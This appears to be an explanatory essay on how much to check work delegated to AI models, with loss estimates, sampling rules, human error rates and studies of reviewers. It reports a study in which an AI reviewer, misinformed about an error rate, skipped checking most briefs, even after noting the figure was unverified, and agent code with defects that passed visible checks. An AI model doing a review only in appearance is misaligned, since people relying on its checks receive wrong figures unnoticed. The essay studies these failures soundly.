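Before delegating a task, an employer can ask whether a program could do it exactly, whether errors would stay local or carry forward, whether a cheap check would find them, and whether anyone could undo them. For three jobs, the answers might be:

| | Coding 5,000 invoices | Porting a library to another language | Screening customers against a sanctions list |
|---|---|---|---|
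| Could a program do it exactly? | Yes, for suppliers that always go to one account | Rarely | Yes for identical names, no for variant spellings |
| Do errors stay local? | Mostly, unless next month's coding copies them | No, because other code depends on each function | Yes |
| Can a cheap check find them? | Some of them, by comparison with the supplier's earlier invoices | Most of them, by running both versions on the same inputs | False matches yes, missed matches no |
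| Can anyone undo them? | Usually, until the company files its accounts | Usually, until the new version changes users' data | Often not, once money has moved |

If a program can do the whole task, there is little reason to give it to a model or a person. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* describes a program that pulled figures out of medical test reports. Its results were fully reproducible in 100 cases, while manual double entry left six errors in 1,100 values, five of them typing mistakes.

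Coding an invoice means assigning it to an account such as rent or travel. A program should code invoices from suppliers whose account never changes, leaving only the rest to the model. A person can then check invoices that are large, come from a new supplier, or are assigned to a different account from that supplier's last invoice. Most of the remaining errors can wait, because an accountant can move an expense to the right account later.

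Agents can do most of the porting, even though errors carry forward, because the programmer can check the new version of the library against the old one, which gives the right answer for any input. The programmer should mainly spend time choosing test inputs, especially for parts of the library that seldom run.

Screening needs the most checking because a missed match will go unnoticed unless the bank looks for it. For example, the bank can add invented customers whose names resemble entries on the list and count how many the agent flags. A person should also review every near match before the bank opens the account.

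### The expected loss

An employer can estimate what errors will cost with a single multiplication:

expected loss = number of items × error rate × share of errors that checks miss × cost of an error

At an error rate of 0.1%, 5,000 invoices will include five wrong ones on average. If checks miss 40% of errors, two will remain, and if each costs $50 to sort out later, the expected loss is $100. The other two jobs might look like this, with equally hypothetical figures:

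| Job | Items at risk | Error rate | Missed by checks | Cost of an error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding invoices | 5,000 invoices | 0.1% | 40% | $50 | $100 |
| Porting a library | 2,000 functions | 1% | 5% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Screening customers | 5 customers who are on the list | 2% | 100% | $500,000 | $50,000 |

Screening has by far the fewest expected errors but the largest expected loss. The bank has about a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing at least $500,000, so a small bank might want more checking than the expected loss alone would justify.

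The estimate depends on the error rate used, and 0.1% may be far too low for invoices. In the Digits test of classifying transactions, even the company's own system got 2.2% wrong. At that rate, 110 of the 5,000 invoices would be wrong, and the expected loss would be $2,200.

### When checking pays

If checking an invoice takes a minute, checking all 5,000 takes 83 hours. At a 0.1% error rate, a perfect checker would find five errors, or one for every 17 hours of work. Unless fixing a wrong account code later costs more than 17 hours of checking, the company would do better to check only the invoices most likely to be wrong.

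*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long a person should spend checking a single draft. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to fix it on the spot, and ten hours to deal with it if it gets through. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. Checking remains worthwhile until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%.

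By this rule, a draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time should get about 12 minutes of checking, and one from a model that is wrong 2% of the time should get about four. Both end up with the same 0.85% chance of an undetected error. A better model therefore saves the checker time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the model's error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. The chance of an undetected error is exactly the same for both drafts only if an error still in the draft is equally likely to be found in each further minute of checking.

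The rule also requires the checker to know the model's error rate. To test what happens when the checker is misinformed, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs of nine figures each. Three in ten briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. An added instruction to treat such claims as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment covers only one model, but many offices also decide how much to check based on an accuracy figure they have never tested.

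### How many clean checks are enough

If a model gets 0.1% of items wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all correct is 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995. An office that checks about 3,000 items and finds no error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. For other rates, the number is roughly three divided by the rate:

| Error rate to rule out | Items to check without finding an error |
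|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A model's true error rate has to be well below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. A model with an error rate of 0.05% would get through 3,000 items without an error only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.01% would fail about a quarter of the time. If the auditor misses some errors, more items need to be checked. An auditor who overlooks 40% of errors would have to find nothing wrong in about 5,000 items, which is the entire batch of invoices.

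The sample also has to resemble the work. Checking three thousand invoices from the same 40 suppliers gives little evidence of how the model will handle invoices from a new one, and the office has to restart the count when it changes its model or instructions.

Showing that an error rate is below a less demanding limit takes a manageable number of trials. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Under the costs Lijo had set, checking was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show that the reviewer was unnecessary. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review corrected nothing.

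### How often people make mistakes

A 0.1% error rate would be good for a person. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pools results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averages results from 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets.

| Task | Error rate | Errors in 5,000 entries |
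|---|---|---|
| Two people enter the data separately and a third settles differences | 0.14% | 7 |
| One person enters the data | 0.29% | 15 |
| Software scans paper forms | 0.74% | 37 |
| People build spreadsheet cells | 3.9% | 195 |
| People extract data from medical records | 6.57% | 329 |

These rates are per entry, so a person who types ten fields from each invoice with a 0.29% error rate will make a mistake on nearly 3% of invoices. Rates also vary between workplaces. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports initial error rates from 0.015% to 2.12% at four sites in the same project. An employer deciding whether a model is good enough should measure the error rate of the staff who do the job now, preferably on the same documents.

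The comparison probably favors people at simple typing and models at everything else. Typing figures from a form is almost pure copying, whereas extracting data from medical records, like coding an unfamiliar invoice, requires finding and interpreting information. A model's error rate of 2% would be poor by human standards for typing but very good for extracting data from medical records.

Small error rates add up for people too. According to Panko, people are usually 95% to 99% accurate when they write or calculate, yet the intensive inspections Panko cites found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets. Panko also says people are much worse at finding errors that are already there.

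### People checking mostly correct work

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Programmers who inspect code on their own find only 20% to 40%. Panko cites a study showing that experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but did not help them find more errors.

AI output may be harder to check because it usually looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Experience with AI agents made no difference, though skill in Python did.

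A visible failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects on the task right after a failure, but 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Because the second group had only 11 defects, the size of the drop is uncertain.

A third of the tasks in that study had a silent defect, far more than the one invoice in a thousand that a good model might get wrong. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. These experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to checking a ledger, but there is no obvious reason why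 a clerk's mind would wander less.

In *EduPanel* (2026), even experts reviewing an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught only 44% of planted errors, and they objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, a person checking 5,000 invoices, five of which contain errors, would catch about two of the five and wrongly flag about 500 correct invoices.

Better displays of an agent's work may not make checking much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

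Planting errors in the work is more promising, at least as a way to measure the checker. If an office plants 50 wrong codes and the clerk finds 30, the clerk misses about 40% (somewhere between 26% and 55%, given the small sample). The office can put that figure into the loss formula. Planted errors may also keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites seven attempts to improve searches for rare targets. The only one that worked inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

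### Adding a second checker

Two checkers who each miss 5% of errors will together miss 0.25% (5% of 5%) if their misses are independent. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 2.5% of errors get through. If both miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 5% get through.

AI checkers do not miss errors independently of one another. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 systems listed in the results caught 93. If their misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500, rather than seven in 100.

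All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a reader needed. Panko says people are also especially bad at noticing what a spreadsheet leaves out. People and models may therefore share this weakness, so an office would do better to check for missing items against a list of what should be there. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which probably increase with each system added.

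Combining different kinds of review can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pairing a review by a different model with one in a separate session caught 56.7% of errors, more than two separate-session reviews did. But the researchers chose this comparison afterwards, and the runs varied widely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer, so a second model may add less as models improve. A different type of AI judge may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model.

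Adding human checkers also has limited benefit. The Society of Actuaries (2008) reports that in Panko's research, pairs did not find significantly more spreadsheet errors than individuals, while groups of four found two-thirds more.

The method of checking also matters. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes entering data twice and comparing the results as far better than reading the data aloud or checking it by eye. An office could have two models code each invoice separately and send only the disagreements to a person. This would catch most random slips cheaply, but it would miss an ambiguous software subscription that both models put in the same wrong account.

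Ordinary sampling is still necessary to catch errors that models share. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in US food-assistance payments. When AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary reviews of other cases raised the number to 25, because those reviews could find errors the AI had not flagged.

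### How companies check now

Finance departments say they already spend a lot of time checking AI output. In February 2026, the market researcher IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers by phone for Sage, which sells accounting software. Sage's *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026) reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI output, and that almost one in five spend 30 hours or more.

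These are managers' estimates, and Sage uses them to promote software that is easier to check. It is also unclear what one widely repeated figure, 26%, measures. The press release says 26% of finance leaders lose expected gains to explaining AI output, while Sage's page on *The emerging economics of AI in finance* says 26% of the time saved is lost. Workday's *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 40% of the time saved, counting rewriting as well as checking. Workday also sells business software, and half of its more than 3,000 respondents held leadership roles, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*.

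Many automated workflows contain few checks. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which people automate work by connecting ready-made steps:

| Feature of the workflow | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any built-in error handling | 1,829 | 30% |
| Error handling linked to a model's output | 684 | 11% |
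| Model output can trigger an outside action with no check in between | 1,592 | 27% |
| A person must approve before an outside action | 167 | 3% |

Much of the error handling only retries a failed step or continues past it. That helps when a connection drops, but it doesn't catch a wrong amount in the right format.

One invoice-processing template has better checks than most. Claude extracts the details from scanned text, and code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person in Slack. But nothing in the workflow compares the extracted figures with the original invoice, so a misread total on a new invoice could go straight into the database.

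Many of these public templates are probably demonstrations to which companies add their own checks. Deployed systems seem to involve people more. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate results. They also cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review a third more work.

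### Whether checks or better models will be enough

Microsoft is optimistic that verification loops and better harnesses can control the kind of errors seen in DELEGATE-52, although it calls reliable long delegation an open problem. The Bun port supports this optimism for software. The evidence is weaker for work without an independent source of right answers, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing output alone. The optimism would be doubtful if random audits kept finding serious errors in work that had passed every check, or if a well-built system with such checks still damaged documents over 20 edits.

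In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability lags behind capability. They think agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before their unpredictability stops mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. For batches of 5,000 invoices, 99.9% accuracy means an average of five errors per batch, while 99.999% means that only about one batch in 20 has any errors.

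They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They concede that a straight-line projection of their scores would reach 100% in three years, but they don't believe it. It would count against their view if new models passed audits of 3,000 and then 30,000 items in quick succession, on real work that included the awkward cases. Their standard is also stricter than many jobs require, since an office can tolerate a few taxi fares in the wrong account.

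Others expect better models to make checking rare. Laban, of the DELEGATE-52 team, thinks near-perfect scores on that test could come soon, and Haiku's 140 clean briefs show that on a simple task, checking even a small model's work can already cost more than it saves. This view would look wrong if audits kept finding that newer models make enough errors to justify the cost of checking. It would also be weaker if errors became rarer but more expensive, for instance because most of the remaining ones were missed sanctions matches. Even if the view is right, an office would have to keep auditing a random sample, since an upgrade or a new supplier could raise the error rate without changing how the output looks.
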